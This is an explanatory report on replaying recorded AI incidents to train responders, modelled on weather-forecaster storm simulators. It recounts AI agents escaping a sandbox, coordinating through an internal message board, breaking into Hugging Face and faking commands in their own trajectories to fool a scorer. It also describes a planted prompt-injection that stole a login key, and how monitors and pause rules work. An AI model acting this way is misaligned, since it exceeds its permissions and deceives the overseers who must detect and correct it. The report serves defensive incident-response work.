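# Replaying archived incidents to train and test AI incident responders

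## What would responders to AI incidents practise?

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system is doing something dangerous, judging how serious it is, and stopping it. Most of the systems that matter here are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites, sometimes for days with nobody watching. One way to prepare responders is to replay recorded incidents. A trainer plays back the record of a real incident at its original speed and lets the trainee see only what people could have known at each moment. Weather forecasters already train like this. Whether AI companies should do the same depends first on what incident response involves, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published a fairly specific account of that.

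### The decision to pause

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, a few weeks after some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It describes a monitoring procedure with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) and pass possible trouble to a series of more compute-intensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity.

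If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company does not define "critical security boundary" in the post, though the boundary between a test environment and the open internet would presumably count.

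The people on call should pause unless they can show conclusively that nothing is wrong, even if they are 80% sure of an innocent explanation. This rule is simple in principle but hard to apply, because somebody has to read an agent's logs, possibly at three in the morning, find the innocent explanation if there is one, and decide whether it is conclusive.

Pauses also disrupt research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended a large class of research runs, those that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company reports that its tighter security standards have brought great cost and delays to its research. A responder who paused work at every page would satisfy the August rule, but the people whose work kept stopping would probably soon lose patience.

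Stopping a model is quick once the team has decided to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which doesn't include the time the team takes to notice a problem and judge what to do. OpenAI designed the system to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure, and if Control Room itself breaks, the models stop producing output.

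Suppose every stage uses its full allowance. The time from the first flag to the halt is then

30 minutes (alert) + 30 minutes (judgement) + 35 seconds (halt) ≈ 61 minutes,

and the halt accounts for about 1% of it. This is a rough sum. The figures come from documents three months apart, OpenAI may have changed the deadlines in between, and an urgent alert may well go out faster than the target. The sum also starts when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which could be long after the activity began. Still, it shows where practice could buy time. Better halting machinery can save at most 35 seconds, while a team that reaches the right answer in ten minutes instead of thirty saves twenty.

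An agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI describes a model that took an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and used it to submit code to a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Earlier models had tried less persistently and given up.

### Responders and the record they read

The GitHub case also shows why a responder needs more than the latest alert. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden or asking the user to approve it if it is sensitive. OpenAI argues that this fails for models that work on their own over hours, days or weeks, because a single action may not reveal where the work is heading. A responder therefore needs to read the trajectory, the time-ordered record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one run. A trajectory can show that an agent spent an hour probing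 the edges of its sandbox, which a single probe might not reveal.

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or overstepped its permissions and could have caused harm. The definition includes near misses because a collection of recordings limited to actual damage might be very small.

A monitor is an automated system that reads agents' activity and raises alerts. It is usually part of a control protocol, a set of monitoring, limits and human checks meant to prevent harm even if the AI system misbehaves. OpenAI's detectors, investigators, paging rule and halt system together make up a control protocol.

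A responder is the person or software that must detect, judge and stop an incident. The division of work between the two is changing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before human response: probes on the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. By the time a person is paged, software has done much of the judging. The person must then decide whether to believe its conclusions, which is a different skill from finding the problem unaided. Practising on raw logs alone would not build that skill.

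Human and automated responders also need practice for different reasons. Engineers can run software through the same recorded incident a thousand times, at any speed, changing one setting each time and clearing the software's memory between replays. A person can face an incident with no prior knowledge of it only once. People also get tired, misread colleagues' messages, and hesitate to wake a manager. A replay partly tests them and partly teaches them, and some of what they learn may have nothing to do with AI, such as who has the authority to stop a run when the usual person cannot be reached.

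### Forms of practice

Emergency planners have standard terms for rehearsals, which apply to AI with little change. The sandbox case, in which an agent has found a hole and is sending files out, can illustrate them.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an AI incident in stages, and the people who would handle it explain what they would do at each stage. Tabletops are cheap and very good at exposing gaps in a plan. For example, the safety and security teams may discover within ten minutes that each believed the other could order a pause. But a tabletop doesn't reproduce the time an investigation takes. Nobody has to find the suspicious command among several thousand harmless ones, and a participant who says "I'd check the network logs" gets the answer immediately.

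In a functional exercise, people do their real jobs at their own desks, using simulated inputs. The pager goes off, the dashboard shows an alert that the organisers wrote, and the engineer on call has to open the log, ring colleagues and choose a response before the deadline. The organisers either disconnect the stop button from live systems or end the exercise when someone presses it.

A full-scale exercise also uses the real systems. For an AI developer, that would mean actually halting jobs, which is the only way to learn whether a halt that should take 35 seconds still does under bad conditions. This interrupts research, so no company is likely to do it often.

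A replay in displaced real time resembles a functional exercise, but it uses recorded data instead of invented inputs. The organisers set the clock back and release archived data at the times they first became available. Suppose the agent found the hole at 02:10, the monitor raised its alert at 02:31, and a fault delayed one server's logs by 40 minutes. The trainee sees a clock reading 02:31, an alert, and a gap where that server's logs should be. The missing logs appear when they did during the incident. The trainee never sees the explanation that an engineer worked out the next afternoon.

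Replaying real incidents is appealing because their records are untidy in ways that scenario writers find hard to imitate. A writer who knows the answer tends to plant clues that lead to it and to leave out the unrelated alerts that would go off around the same time. The drawback is that a recording can only cover something that has already happened, and agents are changing quickly.

A useful set of replays needs null cases, which look worrying but in which nothing serious happened. If every replay ends in disaster, trainees will learn to pause every time and will appear to perform very well. The August rule makes this a serious problem, because the hard part of the job is recognising when an innocent explanation is conclusive.

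### What governments and companies rehearse now

Most publicly documented rehearsals are discussions. In June 2024, US officials, AI developers and cybersecurity companies ran what Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) called the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants thought afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

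The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, organised the exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers this exercise and a later one, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. The objectives concern information sharing between government and industry, companies' procedures in a multistage incident, and weak points in existing plans. CISA has published scenarios from the series, so other organisations can run them.

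These are sensible things to rehearse, and a tabletop is probably the right format for them. The exercises differ from the half-hour decision, though, because they deal with how organisations talk to each other once they know they have an incident. They also grew out of conventional cybersecurity, which usually assumes that an outsider is attacking a system. But when an agent breaks out of its own test environment, responders have to work out whether they are seeing an attack or a clumsy attempt to finish the assigned task.

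Less is public about the companies' own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely form is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but said it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes begins after the responder's decision has gone wrong, and it is mainly about politics, including how the public will react, what Congress will do, and how to brief its members quickly.

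RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of "Day After" exercises with a similar starting point. They concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercises and proposes playbooks for the US government, along with capabilities such as better biological surveillance and monitoring of how advanced AI spreads. This work is preparation for cabinet-level decisions and would be of little use to an on-call engineer.

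### What the advice on loss of control recommends

Two studies examine what should happen when an AI system escapes human control. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that no clear thresholds existed for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and test them in regular training exercises. They also recommend rapid, flexible containment measures.

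OpenAI's August rule fills part of the gap for one company by setting a threshold (a likely breach of a critical boundary), a deadline and a default action. The exercises are less developed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines an incident response plan under which staff triage reports from monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press, assign a severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then establish the incident's cause and scope, contain it, and may hold a retrospective. The framework's section on incidents does not cover how those teams train.

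Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is concerned with catastrophes, but his main distinction is also useful at smaller scales. He separates accidental loss of control, as when many agents interact too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up beforehand, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They work because breaking the link that drives such an accident stops it. An adversary adapts, so for adversarial cases he recommends a planned series of escalating steps, each needing deliberate authorisation. These range from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, in the lowest of his three severity classes, to shutting down power infrastructure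 in the highest.

A circuit breaker needs testing far more than it needs a trained operator. Perhaps OpenAI should make its pause automatic for some boundaries, which would spare everyone the half-hour. But a breaker that trips on every false alarm causes the problems already described, and a person still has to decide when to switch the system back on. Gruetzemacher stresses that anyone who relaxes containment before removing the threat is exposed to it again, and that an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere. A replay that ends when the trainee presses pause would give no practice in deciding when to restart.

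Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, because he puts detection and verification outside its scope. It assigns a different response to each, but in the first half-hour nobody may know which they are facing. He argues that the response should still function when detection and verification work badly, partly because some events could happen too fast for people to make decisions. Practice won't help people with events that fast, so the case for training them rests on slower ones, like the hour-long search for a hole in a sandbox.

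None of this advice specifies replay. OpenAI's October account of its monitoring says the company uses tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks to evaluate and improve the monitoring system. There is no mention of replaying incidents to train human responders in OpenAI's August post, the incident section of its governance framework, CISA's description of its exercises or Curi's report. That is weak evidence about what happens in private, because companies have little reason to publish their internal drills.

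## How do weather forecasters replay past storms?

AI developers could adapt this kind of training from weather forecasting. Trainers at the US National Weather Service, which issues the country's official warnings of tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and flash floods, have replayed recorded storms since the 1990s. In August 2001 the agency sent its forecast offices replay software called the Weather Event Simulator. Forecasters still train on a descendant of it.

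A forecaster's work during a storm is much like an on-call engineer's during an incident. Forecasters watch several streams of data, mainly from radar, and may have only minutes to decide whether to warn the public. They also get few chances to practise on real storms. In *Weather Event Simulator Best Practices*, Ferree, Quoetone and colleagues list the rarity of warning events among the reasons these decisions are hard to teach.

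Early replays ran only at training centres, according to Magsig and Page's *Development and Implementation of the NWS Warning Event Simulator Version 1.0*. Forecasters had moved to a new workstation system, the Advanced Weather Interactive Processing System (AWIPS), which displays radar, satellite images, ground observations and computer forecasts. It had no replay function, so trainers built one for their workshops, but copying that set-up to every office would have cost too much. A Linux version of AWIPS then made it possible to use cheap PCs, and the team put the Warning Event Simulator together in the spring and summer of 2001.

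### Version 1.0, step by step

Trainees used the same AWIPS display as forecasters, while the simulator controlled which files the display could access and the time on the computer's clock.

1. AWIPS gave each data file a name containing its date and time, such as 19980408_2300 for 23:00 on 8 April 1998, and the display ignored files with any other kind of name. A conversion tool put the letter "a" in front of every name, which hid the whole storm.
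2. The trainer chose a start time. The simulator then created links, which are small pointers with properly formed names, to all the files from before that time. The trainee began with hours of recent data to look at, as a forecaster does at the start of a shift.
3. The simulator deleted every warning from the database. Warnings from later in the day would have interfered with the program in which trainees wrote their own, and could have given away what was coming.
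4. It set the computer's clock back to the start time.
5. Every minute it searched for files whose time had come, created links to them and notified the display, so that radar loops updated as they would on a live day.

A weather radar sweeps the sky at one angle, tilts and sweeps again, taking five or ten minutes to complete a set of sweeps. AWIPS labelled every sweep with the time its set began, so following those labels would have shown trainees parts of a storm several minutes early. The conversion tool therefore used the radar's standard scanning pattern to calculate when each sweep would have arrived, and the simulator released the sweeps in that order. Some computer analyses also had too early a time in their file names, the top of the hour, so the simulator held them until 20 minutes past the hour.

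When the simulator checked once a minute, some radar sweeps still appeared together. Version 5.0, released in August 2005, checked every 15 seconds, so nearly every sweep arrived separately. Magsig, Decker and Said warn in *Builds Five and Six of NOAA's NWS Weather Event Simulator* that checking too often could make a replay fall behind its own clock.

Magsig and Page reported one flaw that they had to leave for a later version. AWIPS stored an hour of lightning strikes or ground observations in a single file, so the simulator could not easily announce each new reading. Morris, Virani and colleagues (2011) explain in *WES-2 Bridge* that trainees received the whole hour of ground observations at once, although the stations had reported every 5 or 15 minutes. If the file appeared before the simulated hour was over, trainees saw readings from later in that hour.

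Magsig and Page thought the solution was to replay the raw data and process it again, as the live system does. But forecast offices probably could not have archived the raw data. Later versions instead split and recombined some of the hourly files. Morris and colleagues say that some replays still gave inconsistent results, so the filing convention was still causing problems ten years later.

### What the archive keeps and loses

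The training centre distributes data from some storms nationally, and offices also record their own. Meisner and Rydell, in *Weather Event Simulator Tips and Techniques*, describe a rotating archive that holds the last seven days of an office's data, so staff have to save a storm within the week or lose it. Threatening storms that came to nothing are easier to forget to save than a tornado outbreak, but a training library needs these null cases too.

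Even a saved storm is incomplete, because the radar system produces some images, such as vertical cross-sections through a storm, only when a forecaster requests them. Trainees can't see images that nobody requested at the time. Meisner and Rydell suggest that trainers plan to create these images during the event. This is good advice, but it adds work in the middle of a storm.

Old recordings also stop working as the software around them changes. In the AWIPS build that went into version 5.0, three tools failed to varying degrees on older storms, and the simulator's developers had to find a way to recreate the data. A complete redesign, AWIPS-2, put the whole library at risk. By then the training branch alone had produced about 50 simulations for national use, and offices held hundreds of other cases, perhaps thousands. Morris and colleagues describe a converter meant to save as many as possible,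 but the old system had discarded some of the information that the new one needed.

### What trainers add

AWIPS data leave out much of what reaches a forecaster during a storm, including telephone calls, amateur radio and television. Spotters, who watch storms from the ground, are a very important source, but their reports are sometimes wrong. Ferree, Quoetone and Magsig (2002), in *Using the Warning Event Simulator*, recommend taking real reports from the office's logs or from *Storm Data*, a published record of severe weather, and mixing them with misleading ones, so the trainee has to judge each report.

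At first, trainers had to deliver material such as recordings and spotter reports themselves. Magsig's *Expanding Weather Event Simulator Capabilities for National Weather Service Training* presents a scripting language that let them schedule it. At a set minute, the trainee might hear a recording, see a map with a spotter's report, or get a distracting request. Trainers could also have a question appear in a pop-up window, which logged the answer. They could mark events by difficulty, so that the same script gave an expert more distractions than a novice.

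Trainers can also remove data from a replay. The forecast office in Little Rock, Arkansas, once lost an important type of radar data during several tornadoes. Meisner and Rydell say a trainer can reproduce such a failure by deleting the files for that period.

Version 1.0 already had a pause button, so a trainer and trainee could stop mid-storm to discuss it. Pausing removes the time pressure that is much of the point of replay, but it lets the trainer find out what the trainee expects to happen. For an advanced course in 2005, the training branch worked with cognitive scientists on a set of questions to ask at each stop. The trainee has to state which data matter most, what is missing, how things will look in an hour and what they will do next. Magsig and colleagues reproduce a sample answer sheet with two stops. At 18:30, a line of storms is developing over soaked ground, and the forecaster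 is worried about flooding and high winds. The suggested actions include calling in help and ordering food. By 18:50, the flood threat has faded and a tornado may reach a city within the hour.

Local training officers often have little time to design simulations, so the national trainers distribute guides. Each guide contains several exercises built on one storm, with objectives, teaching methods and evaluation criteria. Ferree and colleagues report that some officers sat through a replay with every member of the warning staff, occasionally for a whole shift, and learned a lot about each person's strengths and weaknesses. Others paired experienced forecasters with newer ones. The veterans could explain things that nobody had written down and that they would have had no time to explain in a real storm.

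Forecasters can also browse a storm's data in any order, without a running clock, which the Weather Service calls case review. This is useful for studying a storm but gives no practice in acting before the outcome is known.

### The training requirement

Forecasters have had to replay past events for most of the time the simulator has existed. Magsig and colleagues describe a 2002 rule that required at least two simulations for each significant weather season, with at least two seasons a year. The National Weather Service's *Use of Weather Event Simulator* (2008) required the head of each office to ensure that everyone with forecast and warning duties completed at least four simulations a year, including a suitable one before each significant season. The head chose the seasons, such as severe thunderstorms, winter weather or fire weather, and had to name at least two.

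The current rule appears to be the National Weather Service's *Seasonal Readiness Simulations* (2022). It still requires forecasters to complete four different simulations a year, but it is less strict about what counts as one. They must complete one before each significant season or high-impact event, a category that includes the Super Bowl and train derailments. They should use the Weather Event Simulator to practise thunderstorm warnings or issuing forecasts and warnings. For other purposes they may study the data with web-based tools, so a forecaster could probably meet part of the requirement without a real-time replay.

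The Weather Service requires at least four simulations a year, so a forecaster who does the minimum will complete 40 in ten years. It gives no evidence in either document that four is the right number. Neither version requires null cases, in which the expected severe weather doesn't occur, so an office could comply by simulating only disasters.

### WES-2 Bridge

AWIPS-2 made the file-name trick obsolete because it keeps a database record for every piece of data, down to a single radar image or ground observation. In the replacement simulator, WES-2 Bridge, each display query for available data includes the simulated time, and the database returns only what had arrived by then. According to *Archived Weather Event Playback Capabilities for Universities using AWIPS-2*, field offices received the software in the autumn and winter of 2015.

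Each record carries an insert time, which is when the item entered the database. This is better than the observation time because it includes the transmission and processing delays that forecasters faced on the day. The simulator can also reveal part of a file, which addresses the old problem with hourly data. If technicians reprocess raw data later, though, the software has to replace the new insert time with a suitable earlier one, and if a record goes missing, the display can't find the data at all. Morris and colleagues therefore specified that the archive should keep both raw and processed data so that trainers could rebuild a damaged case.

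WES-2 Bridge also sets a separate clock inside the display instead of changing the computer's own clock. It sends out a time signal every 15 seconds so that several machines can follow the same storm together. This was difficult under the old design, and most trainees worked alone. Solo training missed many of the problems that occur in real forecasting. The training branch analysed official reviews of past events and forecasters' own accounts of what had caused errors. It found that most shortcomings came from human factors, many involving communication and coordination, rather than from gaps in scientific knowledge or broken equipment.

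People other than forecasters can also take part. Morris describes a workshop exercise with three synchronised replays, one each for forecasters, a television station and an emergency operations centre.

### The workshop for new forecasters

New forecasters learn to issue warnings in a four-month course. The National Weather Service's *The Radar & Applications Course (RAC)* describes about 71 hours of distance learning, followed by a 40-hour workshop in Norman, Oklahoma. Trainees must finish the distance learning before the workshop, so they should arrive knowing how to use the software.

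In the week of training that Flamig and Morris describe in *Training forecasters to warn severe hazardous weather on AWS*, trainees first work through three storms individually, with the clock paused so that they can analyse the data in depth. They then form teams of three, and each team works on a short scenario and explains its warning decisions to the class. Finally, the teams work through four full storms in displaced real time. Each member has a different responsibility, such as one area or one type of hazard, and the team has to redistribute the work as the storm moves. An instructor usually guides each team.

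This takes a lot of staff. When the pandemic forced the workshop online in 2021, one instructor could manage two trainees. Morris, who leads the simulator project, had ten windows open the first time he taught online. He did not expect the online version to work as well as the original, partly because the trainers had to shorten most of the simulations.

The Weather Service once dropped the workshop and taught the course online. Morris says an evaluation then showed that the hands-on part had been critical to the course's success, so the trainers brought it back for three or four days and later extended it to five. This is mildly encouraging evidence for replay, but it comes from the simulator's project lead on Amazon's blog, and he gives no figures.

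*Evaluating Learning and Performance in the Warning Decision Training Branch's Distance Learning*, by Miller, Grant and Gonzalez-Espada, reports how much graduates of the course's predecessor remembered. In the summer of 2005, graduates from that year and the year before were retested on how storms form and develop, and about 40% of them took part. Average scores had fallen from about 20.5 out of 25 at the end of the course to about 18, just above the 70% pass mark. The test was multiple choice, so it measured what they remembered rather than how well they issued warnings in a real storm. National tornado-warning results are more direct evidence of that, though they are hard to interpret.

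Every new forecaster still attends the programme's simulation workshops, and 455 new hires have trained in warning operations since 2021, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Operations Training Unit* (2026). Trainers have also moved the simulator to the cloud, where Zwink, Lindley and colleagues collected data on 193 replays for *Continuing Warning Decision Assessments with Enhanced Simulations* (2024). Demand for the training will probably grow. The National Weather Service lost about 15% of its workforce to federal cuts in 2025 and is now recruiting hundreds of people at entry level, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026).

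### Why storms suit replay

Forecasters can train on recordings of past storms mainly because a warning does not change the storm. Whether a trainee warns at 18:40, at 18:55 or never, the remaining radar data is still correct. This allows a fixed replay, in which the recorded events continue unchanged whatever the responder does. Nobody has to model the atmosphere to work out what would have happened next.

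Forecast offices use the same display software and the same kinds of data feeds, so every office can train forecasters on a good recording of a storm from another part of the country. Meisner and Rydell note that most simulations come from outside the trainee's own office.

Trainers also usually know what the storm did, because teams survey the damage after severe weather and spotters send in reports. This lets trainers compare a trainee's warning with what happened. The record is not perfect, since a tornado over empty fields may leave little damage to find.

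Even a storm replay fails when the trainee asks for information that nobody recorded. On the sample answer sheet for 18:30, the forecaster plans to ask police and radio operators for reports from remote areas and to experiment with the radar's settings. Either step might have produced new information in a real storm, but in a replay the radar data are fixed and any new report has to come from the trainer's script. Someone investigating an AI incident would make such requests constantly, and an AI agent, unlike a storm, may also react to the responder.

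## What has to be recorded to replay an AI incident?

Weather forecasters get most of the information they need from one workstation, so a single archive can reproduce most of what they saw during a storm. But an AI incident leaves traces in many systems, some of which belong to other companies. Developers have to decide what to keep before an incident happens, because deleted logs can't be recovered.

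To replay an incident, a trainer needs the agents' trajectories and the state of the systems the agents touched, such as which accounts existed and which files had changed. A responder will want to inspect those systems directly. The archive should also hold every score and alert from the monitors, including low scores that led to nothing, along with what staff wrote to each other and what they decided. Companies are probably most likely to lose the staff records, since these sit in chat threads and phone calls. Without them, a trainer can't compare a trainee's decision with the real one.

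### Two times for every item

Each item in the archive needs an event time, which is when the thing happened, and an availability time, which is when a responder could first have seen it. The insert times in the Weather Service's newer simulator serve much the same purpose for radar data. In an AI incident, the two times can be seconds or weeks apart.

The release rule is short. At replay time *t*, show only the items whose availability time is *t* or earlier. As a procedure:

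1. Set the replay clock to the chosen start and show every item that was available by then.
2. As the clock runs, add each item when the clock reaches its availability time.
3. If someone changed or deleted an item during the incident, make the same change when responders would have seen it.
4. When the trainee searches the logs, search only what the trainer has released so far.

Trainers could easily forget to limit log searches to entries from before the current point in the replay. Without that limit, a trainee who types an agent's name into the ordinary log tool would get results from the following afternoon.

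Suppose an agent copies a password file at 10:02. The server sends its logs in batches, so the record of the command arrives at 10:15. The monitor flags it at 10:31, and the on-call staff get a page at 10:34. A trainer who sorts the material by event time will show the trainee the command at 10:02, 32 minutes before the real team was paged. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the real team would have had 30 minutes to decide, until 11:04, while the trainee would have 62.

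In a correct replay, nothing unusual appears at 10:02. The command appears in the log at 10:15, and a trainee who searches for it from then on should find it, because a real engineer could have. The log entry should keep its 10:02 timestamp so the trainee can see that the logs are delayed. The flag appears on the monitor's dashboard at 10:31, and the pager goes off at 10:34.

Keeping both times also helps explain the 32-minute delay. Nobody could have known about the command for the first 13 minutes, and for the other 19 the evidence was in the log but nobody had a reason to look. Faster log delivery would help with the 13 minutes, and a quicker monitor would help with most of the 19.

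### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case available, so it is a fair test of whether a real record could support a replay. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents should have been working alone and without internet access, but they used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers.

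In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes what its staff saw, and roughly when:

| Date (2026) | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
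| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage. Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
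| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity on accounts connected with Artifactory | Staff investigated and stopped active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's alerts apparently showed nothing about it that afternoon, and the alert that began the investigation came eight days later. On 17 July, OpenAI staff were asking Hugging Face about the break-in as a worried customer and did not know that their own agents were responsible. A replay that revealed each event at the time it happened would not reproduce their position, because by then the trainee would have known about the agents for six days.

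OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't list them, but the candidates are the May sighting, the port sweep and the compromise that staff found on 5 July. The port sweep looks like the most useful for training because, two weeks before the breach, responders had correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board and had to decide whether to stop the run.

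The decision on 5 July is hard to replay because different people at OpenAI knew different things. By then at least two groups of staff had seen the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders handling the incident. They patched what they had found and let the evaluations resume. If a trainer gives a trainee everything that anyone at the company knew by that date, the trainee starts with a large advantage over the real decision-makers.

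An item's availability time therefore depends on the person or role. The message board became available to one team in late May, to the on-call responders on 27 June, and to the leaders some time after 5 July. A trainer could sensibly run the case with only what the leaders had, to test whether trainees think to ask if anyone has seen the agents doing something odd. The trainer could also run it with everything, to test whether better sharing inside the company would have changed the decision.

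OpenAI's published account still lacks the detail needed for a replay. Its table of key events gives times to the minute, but only two of the entries before the breach describe something staff did. The table omits the May sighting and the 27 June alert, and OpenAI gives only their dates elsewhere. The account also leaves out what the on-call staff looked at on 27 June, what they wrote to each other and why they thought the run could continue. A trainer would need all of that, and OpenAI presumably has at least some of it.

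An archive should keep the monitoring scores and alerts that existed at the time of the incident, along with the version of the monitor that produced them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but the team received no such page. A trainer who adds the current monitor's alerts to a replay is running a different exercise and should label it as one.

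### What trajectories leave out

Outside researchers have seen much more of this incident than OpenAI published. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 trajectories, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

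Even this material was not ready to replay. Each trajectory had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct them within its limits of time and computing power. The researchers estimated the times themselves and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were accurate enough for hourly activity charts, but might not be for a replay in which a trainee has 30 minutes to decide. They also don't show how soon OpenAI staff could have read each line, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

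The trajectories were also incomplete. Resetting an agent's container (the isolated computing environment it works in) could erase recent activity from the record, and some trajectories stopped early. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services, and a copy of the board would not capture those transfers.

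Some of the recorded actions were false. The agents wrongly believed the test's automated scorer would check their trajectories for cheating, so they developed a way to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two organisations mean different logs or different attempts.

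A trainer replaying an incident should keep any false entries in the agent's trajectory. The original responders would have read them, and learning to doubt a trajectory is useful. But to know what really happened, the trainer also needs a record the agent didn't help write.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. Each logged call has a timestamp. The system also records network traffic.

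Their main complaint about trajectories, which applies even to an honest agent, is that a trajectory records nothing smaller than a single action, and one action can set off a lot of activity. In one of their tests, an agent looking for fabricated references in a bibliography ran a short piece of code, which the trajectory shows as one action. The system-level record shows that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of academic publications, to look up seven titles.

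That example is harmless, but the same gap can hide an attack. Bühler and colleagues also planted a malicious instruction in the guidance that came with the task, telling the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshed a cache. A responder with only the trajectory would have seen one command, which finished successfully, and would have had little reason to worry. But the system calls show a program opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an unfamiliar outside address.

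Monitoring at this level did not significantly slow the agents down. Fixed rules applied to the system calls detected four of the five categories of attack the researchers tried, with no false alarms in 50 runs. However, their reliability tests limited each agent to 20 minutes of work. The ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and this study doesn't show what it would cost to store and search system calls at that scale.

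AgentSpy also copies its records out of the virtual machine after the agent has finished. Under the release rule, a responder working during the run would see none of them. A trainer could use them to work out afterwards what happened, but the trainee should see them only if the developer had a similar live feed. Developers should also send such records to a separate system during the run. Bühler and colleagues assume that the underlying operating system is trustworthy, but that may stop being true if an agent gains full control of the machine, as the Hugging Face agents did on some of the machines they were working on.

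System calls don't fully capture the state of the systems an agent uses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For an incident like OpenAI's, the equivalent would be snapshots of which administrator accounts existed in Artifactory at each point, so that a trainee who checks the list at 14:00 in the replay sees the accounts that existed then. The paper also recommends recording the exact model version and its settings, which are needed to run the agent again but not for a fixed replay.

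Third parties hold other evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and because an OpenAI hostname appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. In another case, OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A developer that archived only its own logs would have no copy of what outsiders saw. When it obtains such material, it should record the day the material arrived as the availability time.

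### Public databases and unpublished cases

Ezell and colleagues looked at three existing collections of AI incidents that trainers might want to use, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. These databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions. They lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools the agent used, because the people who file the reports usually don't have them.

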